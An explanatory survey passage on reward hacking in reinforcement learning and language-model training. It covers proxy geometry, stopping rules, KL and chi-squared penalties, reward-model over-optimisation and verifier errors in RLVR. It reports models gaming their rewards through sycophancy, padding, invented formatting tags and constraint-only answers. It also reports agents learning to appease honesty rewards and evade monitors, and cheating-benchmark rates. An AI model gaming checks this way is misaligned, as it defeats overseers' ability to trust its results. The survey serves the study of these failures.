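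If the goal were 20° north of east, each metre along the same fence would still gain 0.17 metres towards it. In general, the goal can fall along a fence only if the angle between goal and proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line at right angles to the fence, which is 30° here. As training continues, the path meets more fences, and each leaves less room for the proxy to rise. The path therefore turns closer to a right angle with the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the goal more likely. This explains why proxies often work at first and fail later, even without noise or heavy-tailed error.

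Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a fall occurs by generating many small worlds, including grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 training runs. This shows that the effect is common even when nobody has looked for a bad proxy. The figure does not estimate how often real projects fail, because real designers don't choose proxies at random and these worlds were small enough to solve without neural networks.

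Even a small angle between the proxy and the true reward can be dangerous if the polytope is much longer in some directions than in others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains geometrically why its agent waits at a halfway point instead of finishing. The flawed reward for waiting is small next to the reward for finishing, so the proxy and the true reward point only about 3° apart. But the agent can wait at every step and finish only rarely, so the polytope is much longer in the direction of waiting than in the direction of finishing. Maximising the proxy therefore makes the agent wait constantly, which earns zero true reward.

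### Stopping in time

If a designer knows that the goal lies within some angle θ of the proxy, there is a point up to which training is certain to be safe. Suppose the next step of training makes an angle ψ with the proxy. Its angle with the goal is then at most ψ + θ, so the goal is certain to rise if ψ + θ is less than 90°, which is equivalent to cos ψ > sin θ. The designer can calculate cos ψ without knowing the goal, by dividing the proxy's gain per unit of distance by the length of the proxy's vector.

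Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose stopping at the first policy *i* for which

(Jᵢ₊₁ − Jᵢ) / ‖Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ‖ < ‖R‖ sin θ

where J is the proxy reward, F is the list of visit counts and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's vector within the space that the polytope occupies. For a walker who knows only that the goal is within 45° of east, the threshold is 0.71. The fence offers a gain of 0.5, so the walker should stop there. With an angle of 20° the threshold is 0.34, and it is safe to go on. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake, so it would carry on exactly when it should stop.)

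In their experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case. However, stopping early lost, on average, about 10% of the true reward in the random networks, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff worlds. The rule stops as soon as any goal within the angle might fall, even though most would continue to rise. The losses also varied widely, and the median in the random networks was only about 0.1%.

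The guarantee depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If that angle is larger than the designer believed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward, for example by asking experts, could estimate the angle or watch for the true reward to decline.

The true reward is easier to monitor when it can change direction only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some methods that apply a proxy when a model answers instead of retraining it, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Training that follows the faces of a polytope has no such guarantee, because the true reward can fall along one face and rise again along the next.

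### Staying near familiar behaviour

A designer rarely knows how well a proxy matches the goal everywhere, but may know how well it matches in ordinary circumstances. *Correlated Proxies* therefore bases its definition on ordinary circumstances. It measures the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Elsewhere the proxy can be wrong by any amount. In the motorway simulation of Pan and colleagues, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave normally. Cars hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so the correlation can't be used to predict what happens when they do.

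This suggests penalising the agent for going where the reference policy rarely goes. Let *g* be the rise in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Let D be the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that the true reward, in its own standard deviations, rises by at least

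(1/*r*) × (*g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √D)

The theorem requires that the new policy do only things the reference policy sometimes does. With a correlation *r* of 0.8, √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6, and the true reward is certain to improve if the proxy gains more than 0.6 standard deviations for each unit of √D. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − *r*²) is the sine of that angle, and the condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. But it measures distance differently, counting a move into rarely visited states as a long one.

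The KL divergence, the usual penalty in language-model training, penalises time spent in states that the reference policy rarely visits less heavily than √D does. Suppose the trained policy spends half its time in some state. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time there, √D is 4.9 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, √D is 50 and the KL divergence is 3.9.

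It also matters whether the penalty applies to states or only to actions. In the blood glucose simulation, *Correlated Proxies* makes health the goal and cost the proxy, reversing the roles Pan and colleagues gave them. An agent can save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This barely increases a penalty on unusual doses, but it does increase a penalty on unusual glucose levels. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

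The table gives the median true reward in three of the simulations, where higher (less negative) is better. Figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
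| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy was disastrous in all three environments. In traffic and glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very unlike the reference policy, and the penalty discourages good departures from that policy as well as bad ones.

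These results also make the method look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that gave the most true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody could do this when the true reward is unknown, as it is in practice. They also found that the trained agents still visited some states that the reference policy never visits. The penalty relies on a second neural network to estimate how unusual each state is, and this network was trained too little to do this accurately.

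Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their bound guarantees at least as large a gain as the earlier one, though both become positive at the same point. In their tests, the new method did about as well on the true reward and better against worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because it optimises for the worst case. It still needs a value for the correlation, and they know of no principled way to choose one.

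All of this assumes a reference policy worth staying close to. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) consider the case where the only one available is mediocre. They train an agent on the proxy and collect judgments of whether its behaviour is better than the reference policy's. They use these judgments to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for whatever the proxy had overrated, and then retrain the agent. This is close to the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended, but uses the reference policy as a comparison instead of a constraint. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although in the experiments a formula based on the true reward supplied the judgments in place of people.

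## Language models trained against a learned judge, 2020 to 2024

Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers of language models had been building entire rewards from such comparisons for years before Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to correct an existing reward. In 2020, for example, researchers used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

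### From comparisons to a score

A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually another language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number. As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, this training generally assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

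1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₀)))

where R₁ and R₀ are the two scores. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

The formula turns any consistent habit of the raters into reward. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and RL can increase the reward by making answers longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), says that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. It cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew longer over training and length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement.

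Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, extremely sycophantic. In one example from Lambert's *Over Optimization*, the model congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. Other learned habits are harder to predict. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

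### The price of moving away

A reward model learns from answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most trustworthy for answers like those. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*. If the starting model answers yes and no equally often, and the trained model says yes 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Training then maximises

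average reward − β × KL

where β sets the price of each nat. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take two answers that start out equally likely, one of which scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, which is fine if the extra point reflects quality and bad if it comes from an apology.

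### A large model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation takes many human judgements, which are expensive. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined the goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always marked as the better one. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or RL, and tracked the gold score.

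The gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero, these curves fit well:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- RL: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, *a* measures how much early optimisation improves performance on the goal, and *b* measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The RL curve is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it near that point.

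For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of *d*² = 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Drawing 60,000 answers lowers the gold score only to 1.16. If a better judge halves *b*, the peak moves to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody would see the decline. For RL, the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1).

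Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the result of a later experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They did not test the RL formula this way, though they did check that a curve fitted to the early part of training could predict the later part.

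RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, and also to cause the same decline through overoptimization. Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate equal amounts of optimization in the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

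### What delayed the decline

In the RL runs, *a* was nearly the same for judges of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the judges grew, so a larger judge helped mainly by postponing the harm.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a test loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Averaged across sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

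Policy size mattered less here than in the motorway simulation, where larger networks found the trick that smaller ones missed. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. At every penalty strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given distance, a stronger penalty raised the judge's proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

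Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the judge. If the coefficients stay the same and each round covers an equal share of the distance, *k* rounds add *bd* ln *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues describe a later study that found this pattern. Repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last.

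All of these results treat the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer. For the sample question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model rightly scored it lower, at −0.34. But the best of 30,000 was a wordy answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Over-optimisation against the gold model's own mistakes would therefore count as success in this experiment.

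In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues divided a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This test would miss any mistake that both halves shared, such as a general preference for long answers.

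### When the penalty fails completely

Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a KL penalty cannot guarantee a good result when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error in an answer's score exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ and is independent of the answer's quality. A policy could give answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Those answers have an average error of 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gave answers with errors above a million in one case in 100,000, the average reward would rise by the same 15, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats.

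Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and its answers may be no better than before. If quality and the error in the reward are instead light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's expected quality grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

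The first theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. The open reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. Even the highest-scoring string from their search, used 1% of the time, would raise average reward by only roughly 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

Heavy tails could still have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and goal is a more likely cause.

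### Newer judges

The judges in those experiments are now several generations old. Research from 2026 still finds over-optimisation with newer judges and adds some information missing from the earlier curves.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

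√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, there is little point in spending more than about 13 nats, and the useful budget is smaller if comparisons on one prompt say little about others. Data also has steeply diminishing returns, since √(ln *M*) is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

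The measured peaks fit this rule closely and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written, so the rule still needs testing on policies that RL has changed.

Many current judges are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to compare short stories and then trained story-writing policies against them. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. Even within one judge's training, a version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy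 than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. A policy in training keeps producing kinds of story that a fixed test does not contain.

These results do not establish that reasoning makes judges worse. The reasoning and immediate judges had different training methods, and the gold model was also an immediate judge, so it may have given higher scores to policies trained with immediate judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the immediate-judge policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, when the policy's gold score peaked, 94% of its stories had the same opening line, which most readers would consider a serious fault.

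Larger judges generally helped here as well, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The effect of policy size is less settled. Under the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, whereas Gao and colleagues had seen almost no difference. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an opposite result for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. With those methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

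### Several judges, or a gentler slope

*PIRA* (2025) divides remedies for reward hacking into those that constrain the policy and those that make the judge more robust. The best-known way to make the judge more robust is to average the scores of several reward models, so that an answer gains less when one of them overrates it.

How well this works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of *J* judges has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

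σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance by 37.5%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge overrates apologies, for example, they will all score an apologetic answer too highly, and finding the mistake requires checking against an outside source.

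In another test, researchers used learned judges to choose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat a simple average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so stronger models may not benefit by the same amount. Ensembles also take more computation to train or run, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, such as several scoring outputs on one shared network or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several.

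Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in the score. True quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably an error. They therefore penalise the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

The table compares this with a KL penalty. The chat column shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers. The mathematics column shows the test accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a small language model as judge.

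| Training | Chat, win rate | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| RL, no penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| RL, KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| RL, gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The collapse to 1.9% happened even though the judge could see the correct answer to every problem. In similar runs with a smaller model, the policy fooled the judge by filling its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags. Adding a KL penalty prevented the collapse, so the penalty helped more than the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest.

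Researchers have tested the gradient penalty only on small models, and its theory assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could steer training towards a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. They did not observe this, but a judge's consistent preference for longer answers might be an example.

Developers have meanwhile moved away from the KL penalty for some tasks because it slows training. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Dropping it without a replacement is much riskier with a learned judge.

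## Language models rewarded when a program accepts the answer, 2024 to 2026

Developers do not need a learned judge when a fixed rule can check an answer. They train the model on problems that a program can mark, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests, and use the result as the reward. Researchers call the program a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

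A program that compares two numbers gives no extra credit for length, apologies or invented formatting, all of which had inflated the scores given by learned judges. It also costs little to run, so a company can mark millions of attempts without collecting more human comparisons. RLVR has made models much better at mathematics and programming, and developers have since extended it from single answers to agents that use software tools over long sequences of actions.

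A verifier is still a proxy, because it checks only what its programmers thought of and could write down. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe an example from Helff and colleagues, who asked models to infer the general rule behind some labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule. The verifier accepted this because it checked only whether the labels were right.

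Verifiers in mathematics and code can accept flawed solutions, because a final number can be right when the reasoning is wrong, and tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls these verifiers exact, but it also cites an audit by Rajan in which 28.5% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark accepted an incorrect solution.

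### One update with a false pass

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like the simpler update described earlier, it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

The result Aᵢ, called the advantage, is the weight that the update gives to every token choice in answer *i*.

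Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the verifier accepts two, one correct and one wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Both accepted answers get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the six rejected answers get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore reinforces the wrong answer as much as the correct one. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare passes more weight. If the wrong answer had been the only one to pass, its advantage would have been +2.65.

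The KL-penalised objective gives the simplest prediction of the effect of many updates. Suppose the starting model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and gives an answer that the verifier rejects the other 75% of the time. The best policy under the objective multiplies both accepted probabilities by the same factor, so one accepted answer in five is wrong both before and after training. With a very weak penalty, the trained model is correct 80% of the time and falsely accepted 20% of the time. Users therefore see four times as many falsely accepted answers as before, even though the share of accepted answers that are wrong hasn't changed.

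Real training takes small steps and may not end at that optimum, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong can change. If *p* is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer and *q* is that share, the model is correct with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The reward rises by 10 percentage points, but correctness falls from 40% to 36%.

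Moya and colleagues derive what makes *q* grow. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The changes that make correct answers likelier than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or the reverse. If this second effect works strongly enough against the errors, their share shrinks even though the verifier never penalises them.

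### Random errors and repeated ones

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes both accounts, one of which holds that training is robust to these errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that noise of up to 20% in the verifier left results within one point of clean training. Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened test suites suggested that the starting model already wrote the same wrong programs as the trained model.

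In the other account, training makes cheating worse. Khalifa and colleagues found that RL amplified hacking even when the model's earlier training had contained only a trace of it. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay learning, halt it early or make it collapse, and that the outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

Separating random errors from systematic ones resolves some of the disagreement. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. Correct answers still receive more, so the model learns to produce them, but more slowly. If the verifier is instead right about everything except one kind of wrong answer, which it always accepts, its overall error rate may be tiny, but that answer receives a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct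 one. If the wrong answer is also easier to produce, training will not favor the correct one.

### When many problems share an error

Li and colleagues tested a narrower explanation in a setting small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For every problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied only how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate stayed constant.

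Before RL, the network was correct 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% over ten runs, and accuracy averaged 84%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% across those runs and fell in half of them. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight, where the share fell by 10 percentage points at one extreme and rose by 66 at the other.

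The reason is that one set of parameters serves all the problems. Suppose a model tries the same trick on 100 problems, and the verifier accepts it on 30 and rejects it on 70. If the model's overall pass rate is V, each acceptance pushes the trick up by 1 − V and each rejection pushes it down by V. The net push is

30(1 − V) − 70V = 30 − 100V

Training pushes the model toward the trick while the pass rate is below 30% and away from it above that, so it can amplify a trick early on and suppress it later. If the model has learned where the trick works, and tries it on the 30 problems that accept it but only 5 of the others, the push toward the trick lasts until the pass rate reaches 86%. This simple calculation leaves out other influences that Li and colleagues found to be about as large, so it indicates a direction but does not predict where training ends. But when they gave each problem its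 own copy of the network, the dependence on sharing disappeared, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

They suggest that how widely errors are shared across tasks could reconcile the two accounts. The errors in Zhang's test suites were specific to each task, whereas the hack that Khalifa and colleagues studied worked on every task. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how widely errors are shared in either study, and the multiplication network learned its wrong answers from examples the researchers planted rather than discovering them itself.

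Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of error. One removed the wrong answer that all problems shared, and the other removed an equal number of scattered ones. Removing the shared error left the network 8 percentage points more accurate at the learning rate a developer would probably have chosen, and 38 points more accurate at a higher one. The verifier's scores were excellent after either repair, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

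A KL penalty did not remove the need to fix the checker. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, a strong penalty kept the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted at its starting value, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

### Seven faulty verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues asked which kinds of fault do the most damage. The task was to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations of values, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features settled each decision. A good explanation cites those features and no others, and the true score runs from 0 to 1.

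They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against seven kinds of faulty verifier, recording the true score in every case. The model's starting score was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |
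| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Checks that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

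The verifiers in the last two rows do not penalise irrelevant features, so the model could satisfy them by citing nearly every feature, and it did. In one run against the verifier in the last row, it went from citing about five features to nearly nine. In the other, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Checking only the decision did harm in a different way, by leaving the model with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The model nearly always got the decision right, so in those steps all the answers in a group earned the same reward and every advantage was zero. Verifiers with an outdated rule or blurred categories did little damage, because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends much more on the ranking within each group than on the scores themselves.

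Whether a verifier can tolerate 15% or 20% noise depends on how many separate judgements go into each reward. When each reading covers ten features, misreading 15% of features puts an error in about 80% of readings (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and the model ended up worse than it started.

The researchers recommend testing a verifier before training by checking how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checks only the decision did so 50% of the time, which is chance level, and the one that checks sufficiency did so 21% of the time. When a verifier can't be exact, they advise making it too strict rather than too lenient. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whom they cite, found that when errors were random, wrongly rejecting answers did more damage than wrongly accepting them. Both findings may hold, because a model can't learn to exploit false passes that occur at random.

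The size of the damage is uncertain. In the original set-up, the sufficiency check lowered scores by about 0.22 points compared with exact training. In ten repetitions with other software, models and settings, the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10 points. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap that they had specified in advance, and none accounted for it.

### Constraints met, questions unanswered

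A user may ask a question and also constrain the form of the answer, for example with a word limit. A program can check the constraint but not whether the question has been answered. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given a request with no constraint, the model wrote an explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote little more than five numbers. This response passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

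Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that pass a program's checks. Across five model set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the average score for meeting constraints from 27 to 45 out of 100, while the average quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the model from before RL as a rough check on whether an answer addresses the question. It measures the probability this model assigns to the answer when given the question without the constraints. Rewarding this probability directly failed because the trained model learned to write repetitive text that is easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit, taken from the original model's answers with and without the constraints. An answer between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least some of the constraints.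 An answer below the limits gets only the verifier's reward, and an answer above them gets no reward.

GRPO can magnify a bonus as small as 0.1 because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group meet every constraint and four of them also earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1.

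With CALIF, answer quality stayed at 4.6, slightly above its starting level, and the constraint score rose to 35. The method kept less than half of the improvement in meeting constraints, which is a reasonable trade-off if much of the rest came from answers that ignored the question. On three other sets of tests, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary RLVR beat them in 14. The quality ratings come from a language model, so they are also a proxy, though not the one used in training.

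### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers have no general way to find accepted errors by examining the data that training already produces. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a problem, A and B, but only one is correct. Both receive a reward of 1 whichever is correct, so training runs identically and leaves identical records in either case. Any adjustment that suppresses only B therefore helps if B is the error and does harm if A is.

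The proof covers methods with no outside information about which answers are correct. A programmer who reads an answer and recognises code written only to satisfy the tests has such information, and a language model that reads it may too. Moya and colleagues propose getting this information by auditing particular accepted answers to establish whether they are correct. Their method uses the audits to discourage accepted errors and encourage correct answers, and it works if this effect outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward. In a test on a language model, correctness had been falling while the verifier's reward rose, and auditing only some of the answers reversed the decline.

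If developers turn extra checks into rewards, models can learn to game those too. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a training run after its agents learned to satisfy a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers. The agents had also begun to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. Mantas Mazeika, one of the *CheatBench* researchers, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*) that if a monitor stands between a model and its reward, training may teach the model to evade the monitor.

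### How often current models cheat

Two sets of measurements from late 2026 differ widely. In September, CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put the cheating rates of nine agents between 11% and 78%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety and security company Gray Swan launched in December, lists rates as low as 0.8%.

CheatBench measures whether an agent cheats when given a tempting opportunity. Most of its tasks are very hard to do honestly, such as proving an open conjecture or factoring a large number without code, and most contain a planted clue that leads to an answer the agent should not use. Opening the forbidden answer counts as cheating even if the agent doesn't use it, but finding the clue does not. The instructions usually don't state the prohibition because the situation implies it, as in a job interview. The overall score is the average of ten equally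 weighted categories. One of these, sycophancy, measures how far the agent's estimates shift towards the user's views instead of counting acts of cheating.

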